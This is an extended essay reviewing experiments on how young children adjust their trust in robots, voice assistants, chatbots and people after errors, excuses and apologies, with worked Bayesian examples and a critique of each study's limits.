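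The effect of age in this experiment doesn't match Li and Yow's. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports that younger children preferred the robot more strongly, while older children increasingly preferred the human, particularly when the human was reliable. Part of the disagreement arises because the two experiments tested different questions. Li and Yow found that young children judged a robot harshly when it had been wrong. A child can like robots in general and still quickly stop trusting one that calls a ball a book.

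Even so, experiments show no consistent trend with age in whether children prefer people or robots. Di Dio and colleagues found a third pattern, in which 3-year-olds leaned towards the human and 7-year-olds towards the robot. The effect of accuracy is much more consistent from about age 5, and it is the best-supported part of Li and Yow's account of a shift from "who you are" to "what you know".

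Stower and colleagues also found that the children tended to pick out an unreliable human, but not an unreliable robot, as doing things on purpose. This might help explain why Li and Yow's younger children went on believing the woman. A person who calls a ball a book on purpose may be playing and still know what a ball is, while a robot that says it by accident may not know. Neither research group tested this link, but the result is evidence that children can settle on a cause without an explanation from an adult or a machine.

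### Asking, believing and obeying

Whether an error appears to matter also depends on what the experimenter asks the child to do next. Geiskkovitch and colleagues gave the same 17 children a harder version of the naming game. Each robot called a different object a "gilly", and the experimenter asked for the "cheena", a word neither robot had used. A child who believes the accurate robot about the gilly should work out that the other object is the cheena. This time the children's choices were no different from guessing.

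Preschoolers had solved the same puzzle in an earlier experiment with puppets. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that robots may be more distracting than puppets, and that two identical robots are easy to mix up, especially after a break in the game. The failure is therefore better evidence of the puzzle's difficulty than of how much the children trusted the accurate robot.

During that break, one robot told the child to put a basket of toys on red paper, and the other said to put it on white. Eight of the 17 children followed the accurate robot. When the researchers repeated the task at the end, only four did, and the other 13 followed the robot that had got every name wrong. Geiskkovitch and colleagues did not count this as a reliable difference. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20 if the children were choosing at random, which is weak evidence in a small experiment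 with several tests.

Still, there was no sign that the errors made children less obedient. That may be reasonable, because where to put a basket isn't a question of fact, and a robot that gets names wrong could still give good instructions about tidying. Their obedience is less reassuring if the instruction matters. Adults behaved similarly in an experiment by Salem and colleagues, as described by Geiskkovitch and colleagues. They reported trusting a faulty robot less but still carried out its odd requests, including pouring orange juice into a plant.

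Choosing whom to ask also differs from deciding whom to believe. In the Chinese experiment, when the woman had been accurate and the robot wrong, children chose to ask her only about half the time on physics questions, and otherwise chose the robot. After hearing both answers, they sided with the woman 64% of the time. A child may want to hear the robot's answer without intending to believe it. Researchers who recorded only whom the children chose to ask would have concluded that the robot's errors had not reduced children's trust in it.

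The number of informants explains some of the remaining differences. In the experiments described earlier, 3- and 4-year-olds accepted what an inaccurate person told them when nobody contradicted her. Li and Yow's children also had only one informant, but the older half still became distrustful after errors. The younger half, who are a better comparison for the 3- and 4-year-olds, were more lenient with the woman.

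Using video instead of live robots probably matters less than one might expect. Children took account of accuracy both when they sat across from live robots in Winnipeg and when they watched recordings at home. The format may have more effect on which children end up in the results. Geiskkovitch and colleagues lost three of their 21 recruits, two who were too shy to interact with the robots and one who was afraid of them. A frightened child can watch a video more easily, but researchers then learn less about how that child would behave with a robot in the room.

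### Trust that comes back, and trust that never moved

Most of these experiments end soon after the errors, but Di Dio and colleagues continued theirs to see whether correct guesses alone would restore trust. Their 94 Italian children, aged 3, 5, 7 and 9, played a live game with a person on one day and a Nao robot on another. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, and the partner guessed where it was before the child did.

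1. At first the partner was always right, until the child had copied its guess three times in a row.
2. Then the partner was always wrong, until the child had gone against it three times in a row.
3. Finally the partner was always right again, until the child had gone back to copying it three times in a row.

Each phase stopped after 10 rounds if the child hadn't reached three in a row. After the errors, children took on average about 1.2 rounds longer to trust the partner again than they had taken to trust it in the first place. This delay was fairly small and about the same for the robot as for the person. The preferences of the 3- and 7-year-olds appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how well each child understood that others can hold false beliefs.

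A machine can regain trust without explaining its error, by getting the next few answers right. This is a useful baseline for judging apologies and excuses, because an explanation ought to do better than that to be worth giving.

The game is an odd test of trust, however, because the partner couldn't see where the doll was any more than the child could. Children had no good reason to copy it apart from its luck, and those with a better understanding of other people's beliefs did tend to copy less. Also, with only two boxes, a partner that is always wrong is as helpful as one that is always right, since the child can choose the other box. Some of the children who seemed to lose trust may have been using the partner's errors to find the doll.

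Errors sometimes have no measurable effect on older children. In one experiment, 72 children aged 7 to 10 worked on a computational thinking task using a Cozmo robot, while a second robot, Nao, either made an error or did not. The error had no detectable effect on how much the children liked Nao, how competent or trustworthy they thought it was, whether they followed its recommendations, or how well they did on the task. The researchers acknowledged that the kind of error they staged might partly explain this result.

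Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Calling for Backup*, staged errors that were much harder to miss. They tested 59 children aged 8 to 10, nearly all of them Portuguese, with a simple talking robot called Simon that a researcher secretly controlled. Each child sat alone with Simon, watched some videos and answered questions. Simon then told the child to ask it to call the researcher back into the room. The first three times the child asked, Simon said it was sorry but it didn't understand. It agreed on the fourth attempt. The sequence lasted 36 seconds on average.

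Before and after, the children rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted Simon, how well it knew how to talk with them, how pleasant it was, how much they wanted to be its friend, and how much they wanted to talk to it again. None of the five ratings changed reliably.

Simon had also just interrupted about half the children by asking a new question before they had finished answering the old one. This made no reliable difference to the ratings either. Most of the interrupted children, 21 out of 25, moved on to the new question.

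In the videos, however, the same children responded to Simon's failures by repeating themselves, speaking more slowly, trying a demanding tone or adding "please". They went from confused to frustrated, and they took longer to respond after each failure. After the second failure, many more of them stopped talking to the robot or started looking for the researcher. They gave up earlier than adults in the original version of the experiment, who mostly kept trying until the third failure and did not go looking for help. Some of the children came back to the robot and tried again.

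Parreira and colleagues regard this as competent behaviour. The child wanted the researcher, used the robot as a tool to fetch her, and looked for a better one when it failed. They suspect the adults held back because they understood they were in an experiment.

This reading is persuasive, but it limits what we can conclude from the experiment about trust in a machine's answers. Looking around for the researcher was the obvious next step in this task, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a child would doubt what Simon said about volcanoes. Failing to understand a request is also different from stating something false. Simon finally did as it was told just before the children rated it for the second time, which may have improved their opinion of it. It also acknowledged its failures by saying sorry each time. Flanagan and colleagues tested separately whether apologies make a difference.

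### What the ratings miss

In Parreira and colleagues' study, the questionnaire showed no effect of three failures in a row, but children's behaviour did change. The mismatch between ratings and behaviour also occurs when the informant is human. In Ronfard and Lane's hidden-sticker game, children lost trust in the person's claims much faster than in the person. Adults in Salem's study showed the opposite pattern, trusting the faulty robot less but still doing what it asked.

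Children's trust ratings can stay high after a robot makes a mistake for at least two reasons. A child who has just met a robot may answer every question about it according to whether she likes it. Stower and colleagues concluded that children's view of a robot's reliability is separate from their wish to spend time with it, and that a mistake doesn't necessarily reduce that wish. A five-point scale is also coarse, so a child who gave Simon a 5 for trust at the start can feel much less sure of it and still think 5 is the closest answer.

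A researcher comparing two explanations of an error could easily misread children's ratings of the robot. Suppose one group of children hears a charming apology and rates the robot higher than a group that hears nothing. The first group might be more ready to believe the robot's next answer, or they might only have found the apology charming. The researcher would need to see how they respond to its later answers to know which.

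### Errors a child has to notice

Outside laboratories, children are more likely to encounter voice assistants and chatbots than robots that call a car a book. Many trust these assistants and chatbots a good deal from the start. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 American children aged 4 to 6 whom they would go to with questions such as how fish breathe underwater. In one experiment, the children chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you", and in the other, between a voice assistant and a teacher from their school.

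The children preferred the assistant to both the other child and the teacher before hearing any answers. Afterwards, they also preferred the assistant's answers, often even when these were circular. Six-year-olds favored the teacher more than 4-year-olds did.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to the teacher, because each child chose the assistant she knew most about from Alexa, Siri and Google Home, while the teacher was just a picture of someone. Haber and colleagues also mention a smaller experiment, with about 30 children, in which 5- and 6-year-olds preferred to ask a voice assistant rather than a person but had no preference about whose answer to believe. So it's uncertain how much children trust voice assistants at first, but they don't seem to trust them less than people on questions of science.

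Older children are choosier when the subject is their own health. In a preliminary University of Michigan project, *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 to choose between a doctor, a grown-up and a chatbot, two at a time. The children chose the doctor over the chatbot 98% of the time, but chose an ordinary grown-up over the chatbot only 60% of the time. A child who trusts a chatbot about fish may well not trust it about a rash, and a wrong answer might matter more in one subject than the other.

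None of these children saw the machine make a plain factual mistake. A mistake can lower a child's trust only if the child notices it. In the selective-trust procedure, mistakes are hard to miss because the objects are familiar and the unreliable robot is usually wrong every time.

A child using a chatbot has none of this help. To catch a wrong answer about the moons of Mars, she has to already know the right one or look it up, and then decide that the mistake is the machine's and not her own.

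A child who misses some of a chatbot's errors can overestimate its accuracy. The chatbot in the earlier example answers 14 of 20 questions correctly. A child who notices all six errors sees it get 70% right. If she notices only two, it appears to have been right 18 times out of 20, or 90%. In general, if the true accuracy is *a* and she notices a share *d* of the errors, the accuracy she sees is 1 − *d*(1 − *a*), as long as she never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. Even if her trust perfectly matched the accuracy she sees, she could still rely on the chatbot far too much.

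A child is also most likely to notice errors on subjects she knows well, which are the ones she least needs to ask about. If she knows a lot about dinosaurs, she may notice a chatbot's mistake about the stegosaurus and get a fair idea of how reliable it is on dinosaurs. But if she then asks it about the French Revolution, she can judge the answer only by the chatbot's manner.

A misnamed ball sounds absurd, but a chatbot's false sentences can be very convincing because they are usually as grammatical and confident as its true ones. Preschoolers do respond to confidence in people. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, children with no other information sided with a confident speaker over a hesitant one 59% of the time. When they had already heard the confident speaker make false claims about familiar animals, this fell to about 40%, which is below chance. Past errors can therefore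 outweigh a confident tone, but they did so here only because the children knew enough about the animals to recognise the errors.

Detail can have a similar effect. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, children chose between a character whose statements were true but uninformative and one who gave real information they could not check. By age 5 they consistently preferred to learn from the informative character, and some measures showed the same preference at 4. This preference is sensible with people, because someone who says a lot about a subject often knows about it, but chatbots can give as much detail when they are wrong as when they are right.

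Both of those studies used human or humanlike speakers, so their findings might carry over to chatbots, but they didn't test that. Direct evidence about chatbot errors is only beginning to appear. In another preliminary project at Michigan, Bakhtiari and Girouard (*Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*) showed children aged 7 to 14 two statements from a pair of adults, doctors or chatbots and asked which speaker had made an error. Among the first 149 of a planned 288 responses, younger children were less likely than older ones to identify the speaker who had made the error.

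The children in this project knew from the question that there was an error to find, an advantage chatbot users lack. The errors also seem to have been grammatical, a kind chatbots rarely make, and older children might find more of them just because they read better. Spotting a false claim in a well-written paragraph without warning is probably harder at any age. The project also examines which speaker the child would go to with further questions, but the preliminary results cover only whether children found the error.

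Researchers who test explanations have to make sure that the children who hear no explanation also know the answer was wrong. When a chatbot says "I made a mistake", it both explains the error and tells the child that there was one. If a comparison group gets the same wrong answer followed by silence, some of those children will go on thinking it was right. Any difference in trust between the groups could then come entirely from learning about the mistake, rather than from how the chatbot explained it.

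## When a good reason for an error excuses it

An informant can make an error and still be reliable. If a girl's grandfather misreads a bus timetable without his glasses, she has no reason to doubt him once he puts them on, but if he was already wearing them, she should check the next bus herself. To test whether young children make this distinction, psychologists have had a person or a puppet make the same number of errors with or without a good reason. In some experiments children excused the errors that had a good reason, but in others, some of them by the same researchers, they didn't.

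### Puppets that could only guess

Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, had 67 children aged 3 to 5 play a guessing game with a monkey puppet. The experimenter showed each child two toys that differed in only one way, such as a black bear and a brown one, or a hard duckling and a soft one. She secretly hid one of them in a tunnel. Players could look through a window in the side or reach in at the end. A player who had only felt the bear had to guess its colour.

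1. In three rounds, the puppet named the wrong toy. For 35 of the children, it had the wrong kind of access, for example feeling a bear and then guessing its colour. For the other 32, it had the right kind and got the answer wrong anyway. The child then looked or felt, and so found out the truth.
2. In two test rounds, the child had the wrong kind of access and made a guess. The puppet then had the right kind and contradicted the child.
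3. The experimenter asked the child which toy was in the tunnel.

When the puppet's earlier errors had an excuse, 25 of 35 children believed the puppet in both test rounds, compared with only 11 of 32 when the errors had none. Taken together, the second group's answers looked much like guessing. Nobody told the children why the puppet had been wrong, but they worked out the reason from seeing it reach into the tunnel without looking.

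A puppet that looks straight at a black bear and calls it brown makes a much stranger error than one that guesses wrong, so some of the difference in trust may be due to how strange the error was. The experiment also had no group whose puppet made no errors, so it can't show whether the excuse protected trust completely.

*When do children learn from unreliable speakers?* (Robinson and Nurmsoo, 2009) describes a more demanding version with 97 children aged 3 to 5 and a puppet called Dexter. The children discovered that a cereal box, a building-block box and a DVD case each held a toy cat. Dexter then said what was in them. For 51 children, he saw only the outsides and said cereal, blocks and a DVD, a false belief anyone might have had. For the other 46, he looked inside and still named the wrong things, such as a cow. Finally, Dexter asked the child what was in a crayon box, looked inside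 and contradicted the child.

Among the children who had seen Dexter make understandable errors, 57% believed him about the crayon box, compared with 20% of the others. Every box so far had held a cat, so many of the children who believed him gave up a well-founded expectation.

This comparison is also slightly uneven. Among children who expected a cat, the Dexter with an excuse said "crayons" and the Dexter without one said "fish", which is harder to believe of a crayon box. But the 35 children who had guessed crayons all heard "fish". Of the 24 who heard it from the Dexter with an excuse, 17 believed it, compared with 3 of the 11 who heard it from the other Dexter. The numbers are small, but the excuse still seems to matter when the claim is the same.

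The experimenter also asked why Dexter had been wrong. Of the 24 children who explained his particular errors ("Because it's got cornflakes on the front"), 18 had believed him about the crayon box, compared with 11 of the 27 who did not. A standard test of whether children understand false beliefs did not predict whom they believed. Children may therefore need to apply that understanding to the particular informant as well as have it. Robinson and Nurmsoo do not claim that explaining the errors caused the trust, and children who were paying more attention might have been more likely both to explain the errors and to believe Dexter.

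### The speaker in the blindfold

*Identifying unreliable informants* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009) found the opposite when it added a blindfold to the selective-trust procedure. In the first experiment, 3- to 5-year-olds watched videos of two people naming a cup, a book and a shoe, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. For half the children, the inaccurate speaker wore a scarf over the eyes, and the experimenter pointed out that this speaker couldn't see. The scarf then came off, and both people gave made-up names for unfamiliar objects.

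Children accepted the accurate speaker's word 71% of the time when the other speaker had been able to see, and 60% when the other speaker had worn a blindfold. The difference is in the direction you would expect if some children excused the blindfolded speaker's errors, but it was not reliable in either age group.

A child might completely excuse the blindfolded speaker's errors and still prefer the accurate speaker, who has shown that she knows what things are called. Nurmsoo and Robinson therefore ran a second experiment with 148 children in which both speakers got every name wrong but only one was blindfolded, so the children had a good reason to prefer the blindfolded speaker. They chose that speaker's word 51% of the time, and even the 6- and 7-year-olds chose it only 53% of the time. In a third experiment, 28 children first heard both speakers say correctly what a book is for, which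 showed that the blindfolded speaker was competent when able to see. These children also showed no preference.

When asked why the blindfolded speaker had been wrong, 82% of the 6- and 7-year-olds said it was because the speaker couldn't see. A child can evidently explain an error correctly and still not use that explanation when deciding whom to believe.

### Why children forgave the puppets

Nurmsoo and Robinson considered whether young children explain errors and predict future accuracy separately. They thought this plausible for 3-year-olds but not for 7-year-olds, and it doesn't fit the puppet games, in which 3- and 4-year-olds did connect the two. Nurmsoo and Robinson preferred two other explanations.

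One possible explanation is that children are more careful about words than about passing facts. A false belief about which toy is in a tunnel matters only until the game ends, but a child could go on using a wrong word for years. It might therefore be sensible to avoid learning words from anyone who has been wrong, whatever the reason.

*Do children excuse past inaccuracy when learning episodic information* (Mount, 2012), a supervised student project, tested this explanation with 118 children aged 4 to 7. Some watched a blindfolded and a sighted speaker misname objects. Others watched the same two speakers misidentify which of eight coloured boxes a teddy bear had gone into. If children were only being careful about words, they should have excused the blindfolded speaker's mistakes about the teddy, but they didn't. Out of four choices, they sided with that speaker an average of 1.82 times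 at ages 4 to 5 and 2.15 times at ages 6 to 7, where guessing would give 2.

Kondrad and Jaswal (2012) also provide evidence against the explanation. Their study of understandable naming mistakes found that children can excuse an error when the reason for it is clear. This suggests that children sometimes forgive errors about words.

Mount's result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because many of the children seem to have been giving each speaker a turn. Children who were trying to be fair may not have chosen the speaker they believed. Some said it was unfair that only one speaker could look, and many thought the speakers would take turns being right. The scores support this, since 62 of the 118 children chose each speaker exactly twice, when guessing would produce about 44.

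Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010), in *Children's Selective Learning from Others*, suggest that children find it harder to keep track of what two people know than what one person knows, and that those who find it too hard may just count errors instead. This fits the results so far, since the puppet games had one informant and the blindfold experiments had two. But Mount also used two speakers throughout, so her experiment doesn't test this explanation.

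The other explanation Nurmsoo and Robinson preferred was that the videos were socially odd. When someone called a shoe a ball, nobody looked surprised or corrected the mistake. Children might judge people who behave so mechanically only by their output, as they would a machine. If so, children may be less inclined to look for excuses when the informant really is a machine.

Mount suggests a related difference, that children played in the puppet games but only watched in the blindfold experiments. The best evidence for this is an earlier experiment by Robinson and Whitcombe that Mount describes. Three- and 4-year-olds took account of who was better informed when they played the tunnel game themselves, but not when they watched a similar game on video.

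Of these explanations, the difference between words and passing facts has the least support. To separate the others, researchers could have a child play a naming game with a single partner who wears a blindfold for the first few rounds. Ronfard et al. (2019), in *How children use accuracy information*, summarise the research as showing that children excuse such errors by age 3, and cite the blindfold experiments as an exception. Their summary seems fair if the child is taking part and has one informant, but four experiments have now found the exception.

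### How much one error should count

A made-up example shows why an excuse should make a difference, and how much. Suppose there are only two kinds of source. A good one is right 90% of the time, and a poor one is right 40% of the time. Before hearing any answers, a child thinks there is a 70% chance that hers is good. She should expect it to be right

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, or 75% of the time.

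Now the source makes one error, with no explanation. Good sources make errors 10% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possibility in proportion to how well it predicted what happened, the chance that the source is good becomes

(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 0.28.

After this one error, the child should expect the source to be right 54% of the time (0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.54), which is 21 percentage points lower than before.

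Suppose instead that the source was wearing a blindfold, and that a blindfold makes good and poor sources fail equally often. The error is then no evidence about which kind of source this is, so the chance that it is good stays at 70%. Once the blindfold is off, the child should again expect the source to be right 75% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the blindfold experiments. A speaker who makes three unexplained errors should fall to about 41%, while one who made all three in a blindfold should stay at 75%. Children who reasoned this way would strongly prefer the previously blindfolded speaker when both had been wrong, but children showed no preference. The first experiment was hard to interpret because a speaker who is right three times rises to about 88%, so even a child who fully excused the other speaker would have reason to prefer the accurate one.

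### Trust that moves with each answer

When errors are unexplained, children's trust follows a speaker's error rate more closely. Pasquini and colleagues found that 4-year-olds preferred a speaker who had named three of four objects correctly to one who had named only one correctly. The 3-year-olds had no such preference and seemed to mistrust a speaker after a single error.

In *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy*, Ronfard and Lane had 120 children aged 4 to 7 play four rounds of a game. In each round, the same woman, shown on video, looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child chose a cup and then saw where the sticker was. The woman was wrong once, in the first, second or third round. The table compares the children's behavior with the predictions from the made-up numbers.

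| The woman's record so far | Expected accuracy in the example | How often children chose her cup |
|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | 75% | More than half the time |
| Wrong once | 54% | Less than half the time |
| Right once, wrong once | 63% | About half the time |
| Right twice, wrong once | 73% | About as often as at the start |
| Right once | 82% | Somewhat more than at the start, but not reliably |
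| Right twice | 86% | Reliably more than at the start |

The order is much the same, although nobody chose the numbers to fit these children. The children seem to have used the woman's whole record, including how many times she had been right. By the last round, it made no consistent difference whether her error had come early or late.

After a single error in the first round, though, children trusted her less than the example predicts. They chose her cup less than half the time, which, with only two cups, means they tended to go against her. Some may simply have switched cups after losing. Others may have considered that she was misleading them on purpose, a possibility the example leaves out. But children who said she had been wrong on purpose were not reliably less trusting in the next round than those who called it a mistake.

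Adults do seem to draw that conclusion when an informant is wrong repeatedly. Ronfard and Lane also tested 62 adults in the hidden-sticker game described earlier, where the informant was wrong six times out of six. Almost all decided that she was giving wrong answers on purpose, and they came to think her less nice but, unlike the children, smarter. Their inference that she meant to be wrong is reasonable, since someone guessing between two cups would be wrong all six times in only one game out of 64.

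In the four-round game, about half of the children heard the woman say after her error, "I'm really sorry. I made a mistake." These children were more likely than the others to say that she had been wrong by mistake, but no more likely to trust her next answer. This may be because a poor source is still more likely than a good one to make an accidental error, since careless people have more accidents. Ronfard and Lane suggest comparing this apology with "I'm sorry but I couldn't see the sticker", which gives a reason that no longer applies once she can see.

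### True and false excuses

If the child wrongly believes that the source wore a blindfold, she goes on expecting it to be right 75% of the time, when its record justifies only 54%. The false excuse makes her overestimate sources with this record by an average of 21 percentage points. Some of them are good sources that happened to err, and those deserve her trust, but more of them are poor.

The gap grows to about 34 points after three errors, each with a false excuse, because the child still expects 75% accuracy when the record justifies about 41%. Each excuse may sound reasonable by itself, but together they can keep her from ever learning that the source is unreliable.

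Refusing to accept a true excuse is also a mistake, and in the example it makes the child's estimate wrong by just as much. A child who counts the blindfolded error against the source expects it to be right 54% of the time when she should expect 75%, so she will reject some good answers. If she isn't sure whether the excuse is true, her estimate should fall in between, at about 65% if she thinks it equally likely to be true or false.

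A true excuse therefore gives the child reason to doubt the source only while the excuse applies. If the source was wrong because it was blindfolded, the child should believe it as before once the blindfold is off. Young children can manage this kind of trust. *Gaining Knowledge via Other Minds* describes experiments in which they believed an informant about a hidden toy's colour if she had looked at it but not if she had only felt it, and about its softness if she had felt it but not if she had only looked. A false excuse protects trust that the source doesn't deserve, and gives the child no way to tell when to be careful.

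To reject a false excuse, a child has to notice that the circumstances were different from what the speaker claims. Children in the puppet and blindfold experiments never had to do this, because all the excuses were true and the children could see for themselves what the informant could see or feel. A child who only hears an excuse has much less evidence for judging it. *Older but not younger preschoolers reject incorrect knowledge claims* reports that, among 48 preschoolers, only the older ones reliably objected when a speaker claimed to know something she had had no chance to find out. Younger children might have the same difficulty questioning someone who falsely claims to have lacked information.

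### What a chatbot's blindfold might be

None of these experiments used a machine, so applying their findings to chatbots is an inference. Flanagan and colleagues' guessing game did use a robot, but the robot never gave a reason such as a blocked view for its errors.

The closest counterpart to a blindfold is probably a lack of access to recent facts. A chatbot that learned from text written before last spring, and has no web access, has no information about who won yesterday's match. Similarly, a voice assistant that picks up "Mali" when a child says "Bali" may give a good answer to a question she didn't ask. In both cases, the error is weak evidence about how well the system answers questions about older facts, or questions it picks up correctly.

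The girl whose chatbot miscounted the moons of Mars should check either excuse before accepting it. "I don't have the latest information" would be false, because astronomers have known about both moons since 1877. "I misheard you" would also be false if she had typed the question and could still see it on the screen. The chatbot had the information it needed and still answered wrongly, so it is more like the puppet that looked at a black bear and called it brown.

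A true excuse is useful to a child only if she has some way to tell when it applies. Children can't see whether a chatbot has searched the web the way they can see a scarf come off. With a voice assistant, a child might check how it transcribed her question, or ask again more clearly. If the answer is still wrong, mishearing is a less likely explanation.

Like a child in the puppet games, a child using a chatbot is taking part, has one informant and wants an answer to her own question. But she often asks for general knowledge that she will keep, and she may not think that a chatbot can lack information. A child with a deductive model, who believes that a machine's answers come from what people put into it, could easily understand that nobody had put in yesterday's results, while a child who thinks that AI knows everything would find this excuse harder to believe, even if it were true.

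Even a real lack of information may not excuse a chatbot completely. The rules of the puppet and blindfold games required everyone to answer, so guessing wrong was nobody's fault, but a chatbot can be designed to say that it doesn't know. Suppose that when a good source lacks the necessary information, it usually says so and gives a wrong answer only 30% of the time, while a poor source gives a wrong answer 90% of the time. A wrong answer is then some evidence that the source is poor, even though the information really was missing. In the made-up example, the child's expectation should fall from 75% to 62%.

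It isn't clear that young children would hold a confident guess against a chatbot in this way. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, compared people's choices with a fuller Bayesian model, which separates what an informant knows from how well she judges her own knowledge. Informants recommended one of two blocks for making a machine play music, with more or less certainty, and the other block turned out to work better. Adults gave more benefit of the doubt to informants who had said they were unsure. Four-year-olds' choices fitted a model that used only past accuracy, and 3-year-olds showed limited signs of using even that.

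However, Gelpí and colleagues also describe experiments by Kushnir and Koenig in which 4-year-olds believed a speaker who had earlier said she didn't know, but not one who had been confidently wrong. The results may differ because saying "I don't know" avoids making an error, while an unsure guess can still be wrong. If so, a chatbot that lacks the facts would keep a young child's trust more easily by saying so before it answers than by explaining its mistake afterwards.

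## What the machine says after an error: mistake, apology or trick

After giving a wrong answer, a chatbot usually responds politely, by admitting the mistake or apologising, often without giving a reason. Flanagan and colleagues' word-guessing game is the closest test of whether such reactions matter to children. Every child's partner started making errors at the same point, and only its reaction to the errors differed.

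### One game, three reactions

The 168 children, aged 4 to 7, played over Zoom with a parent or guardian beside them. Half had a woman called Anne as their partner and half had the robot Nao, both in recorded videos. Each of the eight trials went as follows:

1. The child saw an unfamiliar object and three made-up words. The partner suggested one of them ("I think it is a lorp").
2. The child chose one of the three words.
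3. A bell or a buzzer sounded, and the experimenter said whether the child and the partner had been right.
4. The partner reacted.

The partner's word was always correct on the first four trials and always wrong on the last four. On the last four, the game counted either of the other two words as correct, so a child who avoided the partner's word would have won every time.

In some groups, the partner shook its head after each error and said "oops I made a mistake". In others, it did the same and added "I am so sorry". In the rest, it pointed at the child and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". The two kinds of partner and three reactions made six groups of 28 children.

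The experimenter pointed out every error the partner made, even when the child had picked a different word, so all groups got the same information about whether the partner was wrong. Every partner said something after an error, so the experiment can compare the three reactions with each other but can't show whether "oops I made a mistake" is better than saying nothing.

### How fast trust fell

The table shows how often children and adults chose the partner's word. Someone who ignored the partner would choose it 33% of the time. From trial 6 on, the figures are ranges across the six groups.

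| Trial | The partner's record so far | Children who followed it | Adults who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61% (woman), 62% (robot) | 82% (woman), 80% (robot) |
| 6 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | 4 right, 2 wrong | 25–43%, but 7% for the woman who said "ha ha" | 39–64% |
| 8 | 4 right, 3 wrong | 18–25%, but 11% for the woman who said "ha ha" | 32–46% |

Most children followed a partner they had just met, and did so more often after it had been right twice. They mostly forgave its first error, but the second cut the odds that a child would follow it to about a sixth of their previous level.

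After that, most groups followed the partner's suggestions about as often as if they were guessing. A child who realized that the partner was now always wrong should have avoided its suggestion every time. Either most of these children had stopped paying attention to the suggestions, or some were still following them while others avoided them.

Of the 28 children whose human partner said "ha ha I told you the wrong one", only 2 chose her word on trial 7, and 3 on trial 8. This makes sense, because a person who deliberately gives the wrong word reveals which word to rule out, unlike a person who makes an accidental mistake. At least 7 of the 28 children with the deceitful robot still chose its word on trial 7, but Flanagan and colleagues found no reliable overall difference between trust in the robot and in the woman.

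With results for the two partners combined, children on trial 7 were less likely to follow a deceitful partner than one that had admitted a mistake or apologised. Averaged over the last three trials and all ages, however, the partner's reaction made no reliable difference. Repeated errors had more effect than anything the partner said about them.

### Older children and the robot that said sorry

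Older children were more sceptical throughout. Even while the partner was still right, the odds that a child would follow it fell by about a quarter with each year of age. After the errors began, the effect of age depended on who was speaking and what they said.

With each year of age, the odds of a child following the robot that only admitted its mistake fell by 54%, and the odds of following the woman who apologised fell by half. Flanagan and colleagues report no such fall for the robot that apologised or the woman who only admitted her mistake. Among the 6- and 7-year-olds, the odds of following the apologetic robot were 3.34 times those of following the apologetic woman.

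To see what an odds ratio of 3.34 means, suppose that older children follow the apologetic woman 30% of the time, which is odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3.34 gives odds of 1.43, so they would follow the apologetic robot 59% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.09 to 10.20, so the true figure for the robot in this example could reasonably be anywhere from 32%, hardly different from the woman's, to 81%.

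Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children hear a person's apology as good manners but take a machine's as sincere, perhaps even as a promise to do better, because they don't expect a machine to apologise. Other research they cite supports the claim about people. Children aged 7 to 9 distinguish willing apologies from forced ones, and 5- and 6-year-olds are less forgiving of someone who keeps giving the same apology for the same offence, although the robot repeated itself just as much as the woman did.

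Another possibility is that children forgive robots more easily whether or not the robots apologise. In the doll-finding game described earlier, Di Dio and colleagues found that securely attached children regained trust in the robot faster than in the person once their partner was right again. They suggest that a robot may be more "forgivable" because the child has no emotional bond with it. But this can't fully explain Flanagan and colleagues' result, because their older children weren't lenient with the robot that said only "oops".

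If the apology worked because it was unexpected, its effect may wear off. Children who hear chatbots apologise every day may come to treat a machine's "I'm so sorry" the way they treat a person's.

The apology may also have had no effect. Designers most need to know whether the robot did better with an apology than without one, and Flanagan and colleagues don't report a reliable difference of that kind among the older children. They compare the apologetic robot with the apologetic woman, and show that trust fell with age for one robot but not the other. Adding "I am so sorry" seems to have raised older children's trust in the robot and lowered their trust in the woman, a slightly odd pattern that chance can easily produce in small groups.

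The groups were so small that in a group of 28, each child accounts for 3.6 percentage points, and probably only about half of each group was aged 6 or 7. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference between the groups, but it usually takes many more children to establish an effect that depends on the partner, the reaction and the child's age together. The researchers also chose this analysis after registering a different plan, so the result justifies another experiment but is too weak to support a design rule.

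The children were mostly from well-off American families, and 98% of their main caregivers had a college degree. Each child played once, for about 10 minutes, and may not have known whether the partner on the screen was responding live.

### How the children explained the errors

When the experimenter asked why the partner had started giving wrong answers, children who had heard "ha ha I told you the wrong one" were more likely than the others to say that the partner meant harm ("he tried to trick me"). In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, hardly any children thought Nao had meant to hurt somebody's toe. Children seem slow to suspect a machine of bad intentions, but more willing to do so when it says it tricked them.

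Some children gave reasons that none of the partners had offered, such as that the robot was broken or that the game had got harder. A child may therefore believe their own explanation of an error over the machine's. A child who hears "oops I made a mistake" and concludes that the robot is broken has reason to distrust its next answer, even though "oops" by itself suggests that the next answer will probably be fine.

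Belief in the robot's mind made no difference to trust in this game, but children who thought the robot knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more. They gave this opinion after the game, so it may have been a reason they followed the robot or a result of following it.

### Trust the partner had not earned

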